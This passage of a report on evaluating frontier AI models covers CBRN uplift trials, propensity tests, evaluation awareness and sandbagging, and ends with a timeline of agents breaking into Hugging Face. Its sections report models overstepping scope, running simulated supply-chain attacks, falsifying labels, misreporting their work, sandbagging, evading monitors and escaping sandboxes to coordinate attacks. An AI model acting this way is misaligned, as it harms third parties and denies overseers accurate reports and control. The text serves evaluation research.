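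Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) turn the vague wording of developers' capability thresholds into criteria that researchers can test in a trial. Their paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, comes from Amazon and Nemesys Insights and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The criteria for biological weapons require participants who have completed at least one relevant college course but have no degree in the subject. Each participant's plan must be for an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties and must cover most of the steps, from getting materials to deployment. The central criterion is material uplift, meaning the model improves plans by a meaningful and statistically significant amount compared with public tools. Other criteria cover whether the model teaches as well as an experienced instructor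 with a doctorate, and how reliably its users would succeed.

Gupta and colleagues tried the criteria in a study with three groups.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a plan with a search engine | Revise it with the model |
| B | Write a plan with a search engine | Not present |
| C | Write a plan with the model | Not present |

Comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B measures *generative uplift*, the benefit of having the model from the start. Comparing group A's original and revised plans measures *revisionist uplift*, the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan. Experts who didn't know which group each plan came from graded each step for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The tests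 took place under controlled conditions before the model's release, so the result doesn't show what customers could get from the released model.

Nobody in the study revised a plan without the model, so the measure of revisionist uplift includes whatever group A would have gained anyway from a second day and a fresh look. Asking group B to return and revise their plans with a search engine would fix this.

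The requirement for statistical significance is a more serious problem. Small trials are less likely to reach significance, so a developer that recruits fewer people is less likely to find that its model has crossed the threshold. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would count as showing no material uplift, although it couldn't exclude a doubling. An equivalence test would require the developer to collect enough data to exclude a dangerous effect before claiming that there wasn't one.

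The grades are also predictions. When an expert gives a step a 40% chance of success, nobody tests whether a novice could do it. Hong and colleagues report that experts and top forecasters expected 27% of novices with models and 12% of those without to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the forecasts were too high for both groups, and much more so for the group with models. Experts who grade plans could make a similar mistake. If a model makes a plan read more professionally but no easier to carry out, they may record uplift that would disappear in a laboratory.

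## Tests of what a model tends to do

Propensity tests count actions that nobody asked the model to take, such as deleting files without permission, misreporting its work, or attacking a computer outside the exercise. Capability tests and human trials start instead from a task someone wants done.

One success can establish that a model has an ability, but evaluators who see one misdeed know only that the model sometimes misbehaves. To measure how often, someone has to choose a set of situations in which the model could misbehave, and evaluators then calculate the fraction in which it does.

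Tests of propensity also have no best set-up to aim for. A harness that raises a hacking score gets evaluators closer to what the model can do. But how often a model lies depends on the situation, so a prompt that produces more lying doesn't give a more accurate rate. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI doesn't try to settle how they should test claims about propensity, and notes that harnesses built for longer tasks may change the unintended behaviour too.

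### How the choice of scenarios changes the rate

Suppose two models have to repair a failed backup, and each sometimes breaks into the server as a shortcut. How often each model does this depends on the situation.

| Situation | Model A breaks in | Model B breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| It has the password | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| It lacks the password but can ask for it | 2% | 1% |
| It lacks the password and nobody answers | 40% | 10% |

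The overall rate is a weighted average,

rate = Σ *w*<sub>*s*</sub>*r*<sub>*s*</sub>,

where *w*<sub>*s*</sub> is the share of runs in situation *s* and *r*<sub>*s*</sub> is the model's rate in that situation. Evaluators who choose different shares get very different answers.

| Shares of the three situations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use: 98%, 1.9%, 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| Equal shares | 14% | 3.7% |
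| Stress test: 10%, 20%, 70% | 28% | 7.2% |

Model A's rate is more than 300 times higher in the stress test than in ordinary use, although the model is the same. A looks safer than B in ordinary use, but B looks safer in the other two. These numbers are invented, but real tests have produced the same kind of reversal.

### Hand-built scenarios

The oldest method is to write a situation that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, run it many times, and count how often the model does so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such tests. In one, the model is doing office work when it encounters a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and it fails if it looks for a way around the barrier. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have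 learned from it. Most of the situations were low-stakes.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI ran another test. It took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second, easier flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy, or honeypot, in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

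OpenAI selected problems that would tempt a model to cheat, so the 55.4% figure is weak evidence of how often Sol cheats in general. Astra's zero is similarly narrow, since it covers two planted services in one kind of exercise. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to imitate the honeypot, but its training does penalise cheating on other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that the training's effect extends to a new setting. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a model faking good behaviour could pass, and that even a misaligned model that wasn't faking could pass many of OpenAI's published tests.

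A model's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its situation. In a set of simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI added its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, that rate fell to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate changed little, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Users get the policy by default, so the results with it are closer to their experience, but the results without it are more informative about a customer who builds a product on the model and leaves the policy out.

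### One model testing another

Writing scenarios by hand is slow and tends to cover only situations researchers have already thought of. Automated auditing uses other AI models to do much of the testing. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, starts from a short instruction, such as "find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager." An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the results of any tools the tested model uses, and adapts to what that model does. A judge model scores the transcript. Bloom, which Anthropic released later that year, starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often it occurs.

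Petri is better suited to searching for problems, and Bloom to measuring how often they occur. With both tools, the results still depend on which situations are chosen, because an auditor that pushes the model harder will find a higher rate of problems. Researchers also have to check the judge's verdicts against human ones, as with any automated grader.

AISI used an internal version of Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. In one of AISI's own hacking evaluations that July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the eventual victim will install) on real people who had nothing to do with the test, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes. AISI wanted to know whether other models would do the same.

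Each scenario gave the model a difficult hacking challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, with internet access apparently left on by accident. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), most scenarios opened with a made-up compaction summary, which let AISI start the model partway through a long job and control what the model knew. Other AI models wrote the output of every command, so nothing could reach a real network. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that would normally block such activity.

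Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers, using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipping malicious code into open-source projects, all of them simulated.

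Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's honeypot and much worse on AISI's test, although both test whether a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. It's therefore misleading to treat staying within scope as a single tendency. Astra may have learned not to attack the systems that run a test without learning to leave other people's software alone. Differences in ability may also explain some of the gap, because AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks. A less capable model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was.

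AISI also varied the instructions. In early results that OpenAI published, Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the problem, then, came from Astra treating whatever the rules didn't forbid as allowed. A developer can prevent most of it by adding a sentence that forbids the behaviour, but people who give agents work often leave that sentence out. The rate was 12% in the early results and 29.2% in the later ones, which suggests that it also depends on smaller details of the test.

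Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Evaluators have to decide whether to judge such a run strictly, on the grounds that Astra knew no person had approved the attack, or leniently, because it asked and got an answer.

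Under these conditions, Astra would carry out a serious attack that nobody had requested, and more often than its predecessors. The tests don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, where few people ask a model to solve a nearly impossible hacking challenge and the released product has safeguards meant to block such attacks. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model may act differently if it identifies the targets as possibly fake. Simulated developers may also be easier to fool than real ones. AISI says only that it is "possible" that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. Because AISI modelled the scenarios on a known incident, they can't reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no model has yet shown, which AISI calls an urgent and open problem.

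### Replaying real work

A developer can take test situations from its own records instead of inventing them. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, then had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. A simulator supplied the tool results, running code in a reconstructed workspace where necessary. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

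Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at that level (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand comparisons. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used the token to read Slack messages as that service. Milder flags were also less common for Astra (13.62% of tasks) than for Sol (19.46%), although Astra searched for credentials more often.

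OpenAI checked the simulation by showing a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so this one was fairly convincing.

Replay has its own weaknesses. Other models wrote the earlier part of each conversation, so the test can't show problems that Astra's own earlier actions would have caused in a long task. The tasks also come from OpenAI's engineers, and the company says the results are more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than among its customers. Finally, the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to see.

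*GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card on LessWrong, rejects the inference that a model is better aligned because it gets fewer flags on mundane tasks. That objection seems right for claims about rare, high-stakes situations, which hardly appear in the sample. But replay is the best of these methods for predicting how often engineers will find next month that an agent has done something they object to.

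Putting the results side by side shows how little any one of them says about the others.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Completes an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Earns a severe flag in replayed office work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

### What a clean record can rule out

A model that never misbehaves in testing may still misbehave after release, because companies run thousands of tests and customers use the model millions of times. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. As with the model that failed all forty hacking tasks, the upper limit is the rate that makes this chance 5%:

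*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003.

If a model shows no failures in 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Dividing three by the number of failure-free runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

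OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks produced no flags at severity 4, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. A sample of that size still can't rule out a true rate of about 55 per million.

A small test can easily miss a real behaviour. Apollo Research put models in a simulated research project on AI welfare, where they could falsify data labels. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. As models improve and failures become rarer, evaluators need many more runs to find them.

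The formula can also give a limit that is too low. If the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and a model behaves the same way every time in a given scenario, there are only 100 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 3%. If the judge catches only half of all misbehaviour, the limit doubles. The limit also doesn't cover situations left out of the test, however many runs there are.

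Evaluators can learn more from their runs by concentrating them on the most tempting situations. In the backup example, the most tempting situation made up 0.1% of ordinary use, so a thousand runs drawn at random would include it about once. If evaluators instead devote all 1,000 runs to it and see no break-ins, it adds at most about 0.001 × 0.003, or three per million uses, to the overall break-in rate. They would still need to test the other situations separately and to know how common each one is, and usually nobody knows how common the most important situations are.

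### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them from AISI, made the best-known criticism of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their animals.

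They argued that many of the scenarios are contrived. If researchers give a model a strong goal, block every legitimate route to it and leave one illegitimate route open, the model's choice of that route may be due more to the scenario than to the model. Anthropic's answer is that such tests are meant to find the most concerning actions a model might take if it had the opportunity, regardless of how likely that opportunity is in the real world. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic gave this aim when it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. That is a good reason to run contrived scenarios, but not to quote their results as rates at which models misbehave in practice.

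The criticism has also become somewhat weaker since 2025, because models have done comparable things without a contrived scenario. AISI's supply-chain test and OpenAI's honeypot both imitate real incidents. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which it had designed to measure skill rather than to tempt models into misbehaving. These cases don't show that the behaviour is as common outside contrived tests as it is in them.

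Summerfield and colleagues also objected that many studies lacked control conditions. If a model lies in 20% of runs when it has a reason to lie, researchers need to know how often it says false things without one. Newer tests do better. AISI's comparison of vague and explicit rules is one such control, and it considerably changes the interpretation of the result. Apollo ran 20,000 further trials in which the prompt explained how inaccurate labels would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The falsification therefore seems to depend on the consequences the model expects, so random error is a less likely explanation. Apollo still warned against reading much into the low rates, because it had only three days with the model and Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested.

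They also object to describing a model as scheming or deceptive, because this attributes an intention that the evidence may not support. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting actions that another team can check, such as "changed the labels in 17 of 10,000 runs". OpenAI's definition of severity 3 similarly depends on what a user would object to rather than on the model's intent.

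But researchers still need to ask what the model intended, because the answer affects the remedy. Clearer rules should fix most of the problem if Astra attacked outside targets because it misread the rules, but they may not if it understood them and judged that the goal mattered more. The evidence so far gives some support to the milder explanation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks aren't doing so to pursue a long-term goal. He also says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested.

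### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Despite these weaknesses, tests of propensity have begun to determine whether models are released. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

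OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the newer model did worse than an older one on the same tests. Such a comparison is much easier to defend than an absolute rate, provided that the tests resemble the work customers will give the model and that both models are equally able to recognise a test.

Jain's explanation didn't include a numerical limit for the model, which makes OpenAI's standard hard for outsiders to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The new model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. OpenAI had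 held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better at this than GPT-6.1 Astra, but without a published limit and the rates for both models, outsiders can't tell how much better it is or how much misreporting OpenAI will accept.

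## When a model knows it is being tested

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with an older model on the same tests. Such a comparison is fair only if each model behaves in tests as it does in real use. This is getting harder to assume because newer models often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

When people say a model knows it is being tested, they may mean that it recognises the test, that it says so in its written reasoning, or that it behaves differently as a result. Only the change in behaviour distorts the score. A learner driver who knows the examiner is in the car still gives a fair picture of her driving if she drives as she always does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently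 of the ability to act on that recognition.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths.

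Models can also mistake real work for a test. AISI notes in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra that, in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking targets outside their task. A model that behaves worse when it thinks it is in a simulation could therefore do damage during real work.

### Apollo's sandbagging tests of GPT-5.5

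A model might have a reason to do badly on a test, for instance if a high score would lead its developer to remove an ability or withhold the model. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed ("sandbagged") to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo later gave GPT-5.5 similar tests, in which the model could work out that high scores might block its deployment or trigger "unlearning" (further training that removes a skill). According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on both versions of a simpler test and scored 99.6% on a harder one, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any test of this kind.

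However, in 52% of the harder test's samples, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being tested, compared with 0% when the model had no incentive to fail. In some samples, the model labeled the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

The reassuring interpretation is that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, whether or not it recognises a test. The more worrying one is that it answered correctly because it realised Apollo was looking for sandbagging, in which case the result shows only how the model behaves when it suspects such a check. OpenAI saw little evidence of deliberate underperformance in the answers, but thought the signs of awareness were a reason for caution.

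The results fit the reassuring interpretation somewhat better. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would still have scored about 99.2% on those samples. The worrying interpretation is therefore right only if the model silently recognised the test in nearly all of them. That is plausible, because AISI's results for Opus 4.6 show that silent recognition can be common.

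The 0% in the comparison condition suggests that the stated incentive revealed the test. Most capability tests contain no such incentive, so a model may be less likely to suspect a check for sandbagging. But Apollo's test can't show what a model would do if it worked out for itself that a high score was against its interests.

On one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. On another, its accuracy didn't drop when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. If both results had come from the same test, they would have been good evidence that the model wasn't passing by guessing what Apollo wanted.

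### Why sandbagging matters for capability tests

An argument from inability relies on low scores, and sandbagging lowers scores. In the earlier formula for interpreting a failed test, sandbagging increases the miss rate, *m*. With a miss rate of 5%, a model that failed had about a 5% chance of being dangerous. Adding a 10% chance that a capable model would sandbag raises the miss rate to 14.5% and the chance of danger to about 13%.

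Running more tests helps less when a model is hiding an ability than when testers have failed to elicit it. A harness that fails on one hacking suite may work on another, but a model with a reason to hide its hacking ability could hide it on both. Detection isn't dependable either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag on instruction without alerting monitors built to detect it.

Sandbagging lowers a model's score, so it hardly affects thresholds that a developer already says its model has crossed. Fine-tuning recovers most of the abilities that password-locked models hide, but few outside evaluators have the access needed to fine-tune a model.

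The risk is greatest when a developer uses a model's failure on a test as evidence that the model remains below a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and worries about sandbagging. A small drop could also be due to chance or to more refusals, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How often models mention being tested

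In a joint 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI found that verbalised awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. More recent system cards give higher figures for some finished models.

| Tests | Share of samples with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Apollo, for the GPT-5.5 system card | GPT-5.3 Codex 11.7%, GPT-5.4 17.3%, GPT-5.5 22.1% |
| Apollo, for the GPT-5.6 system card | GPT-5.5 43%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% |
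| Apollo, for the GPT-6 Astra system card | GPT-5.5 27.7%, GPT-6 Astra 41.1% |
| Anthropic, for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | Opus 5 32%, Mythos 5.1 35%, Opus 5.5 36%, Mythos 5.2 43% |

GPT-5.5 appears in three rows with three different rates. The tests, model versions and reasoning settings weren't all the same, so models can be compared within a row but not between rows. Reasoning effort alone can noticeably change the rate, as when Astra's rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo warned that Sol's low rate could mean either that the model recognised fewer tests or that its awareness was harder to see.

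According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's figures come from an investigator that used tools to read the model's internal activity and a judge that scored how far any awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. The percentages count only transcripts in which the judge connected awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

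*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level in a few months.

### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI does this by replaying real Codex tasks, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

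OpenAI checked whether this affected the comparison by removing every task on which either model had shown awareness. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% on the full set. Verbalised awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although awareness that the models didn't verbalise still could.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and suspiciously convenient obstacles. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter descriptions of tests and oversight methods out of training data, but acknowledges that the case for this so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments.

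### Changing one cue

In a paired test, evaluators run the same task twice, changing only one clue that it's a test, and compare the results. This directly measures how the clue changes the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this on a task with a tempting shortcut. One version of the prompt began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

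| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. A third version that asked for honest work without mentioning a test would help separate the two effects.

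A larger study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found that what a model thinks a test is for may matter more than whether it recognises the test. The study compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitted that its AI models detect when they are being evaluated* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

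Models respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was checking their resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). In the second case, they presumably took the warning for a planted trick.

These figures alone can't show that the guesses caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what the models were told. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose substantially improved their performance, and telling them a wrong one made it substantially worse. A model that learns the test is about respecting warnings has practically been told what to do, so the improvement isn't surprising. The harm from a wrong purpose is more informative because it shows that a test can make a model look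 worse than it is. However, the test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

Evaluators usually have another AI model search the tested model's reasoning for signs of awareness, so the measured rate of awareness depends on what they ask it to count. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks, such as a comment that a scenario feels simulated. OpenAI also uses a narrower category, "oversight gaming", for cases where a model seems to act on such reasoning in a way that makes the test less meaningful. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement relies on interpreting the reasoning and can't establish what caused the behaviour.

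In some tests, models rarely reason explicitly about being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found an extremely low rate, but says models are probably sometimes aware of the test without mentioning it.

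To check how much a model's reasoning reveals about what influenced its answers, researchers can plant a known influence. OpenAI adds a hint to a question, sees whether it changes the model's answers, and has a monitor try to detect the influence from the reasoning alone. On some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning appeared independent of that opinion. A model's suspicion that it is being tested could presumably also influence its answers without appearing in its reasoning.

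If a model recognizes a test without saying so, researchers have to examine its internal activity to find out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using that activity. The probes scored above 0.7 on all six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it.

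To check whether knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and run the test again. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the signal modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

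Such edits can also damage a model's general ability, which may itself cause misbehavior. Anthropic therefore made random changes to the model's internal activity as a comparison. In a discussion on Igor Ivanov's page, one participant suggests choosing random changes that reduce performance as much as the edits do, which would be a better control. Another points out that Anthropic didn't rerun all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed.

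To check whether editing a model's internal activity reveals how it acts outside tests, researchers can try it on a model whose behaviour they already know, as they do with password-locked models. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then edited its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) combined such edits with rewritten prompts and changed small models' behaviour in 70.58% of cases, on 200 prompts chosen because they provoked strong awareness. The method may still fail on a leading model that learned to recognise tests on its own, and most outside evaluators lack the access needed to try it.

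### Are behavioural tests becoming useless?

The research group CaML asked in a poll whether safety and alignment benchmarks will become useless, meaning that people should no longer treat the results as evidence of how models behave outside tests. Some evaluators already doubt particular results, as Apollo did with Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

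A simple calculation shows when awareness ruins a result. Take the worst case, in which a model never misbehaves if it recognises the test. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs, then

rate when it doesn't recognise the test = measured rate / (1 − *a*).

| Share of runs recognised | Rate behind a measured 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

If Astra's reasoning revealed all its awareness, correcting for it would only about double the measured rate of misbehaviour, even at the highest reasoning setting. But if a model silently recognises 99% of tests, its true rate could be a hundred times the measured one. A thousand runs without misbehaviour normally put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate, but if the model recognised 990 of them, only ten are informative and the limit rises to about 26%.

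The evidence so far is less extreme than this worst case. Suppressing awareness in Opus 4.6 had only modest effects, and OpenAI's six models behaved worse in the test than in real use. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. However, Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of being tested caused models to scheme less, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. Their special training had cut deceptive behaviour from about 13% to 0.4%, but part of that drop may have occurred because the models knew they were being tested. The effect seems to vary with the model and the test, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction.

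For now, most behavioural results are still useful, but a model's awareness that it is being tested makes them less certain. OpenAI found that models with better scores on its warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped rank them even though the rates it measured were inaccurate. Awareness casts much more doubt on the claim that a model would never do something rare and serious, because situations that tempt a model to do such a thing often look like tests.

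Even rankings can mislead when one model changes its behavior more than another in response to tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 when the line about a benchmark was left out, and nearly eight times as often when it was included. Developers that claim a new model is better behaved should therefore publish a paired test alongside the comparison.

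## Incidents, field data and investigations inside companies

Unlike paired tests, which show how one clue changes a model's behaviour, incidents can show what a model does to a real company or person. When an agent breaks into somebody's servers, nobody has to argue that the task was realistic or that the result would carry over outside the test. A single well-documented incident can refute a claim that a model is unable or unwilling to do something, however many tests seemed to support it.

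Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often something happens. Roughly,

reported incidents = runs × incidents per run × share noticed × share disclosed,

and outsiders usually know only the number on the left. A company that reports ten incidents may have worse-behaved models than one that reports two, or it may have better monitoring and be more open about what it finds. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

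Incident reports often arrive weeks or months after the event. It's also hard to tell whether the model, its instructions or its surroundings caused the incident, because nobody ran the same job at the same time with a different model as a control.

Another limitation is that the best-documented incidents of 2026 all began inside evaluations. The victims were real, but the models were working on test problems with some safeguards turned off, and may have mistaken the victims for part of the exercise.

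### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

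Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the vulnerability the agent was supposed to use couldn't be exploited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. About 1,200 agents found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

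GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did much of the work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents stuck on impossible training tasks leave messages for one another, and some reach the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they decide not to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
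| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

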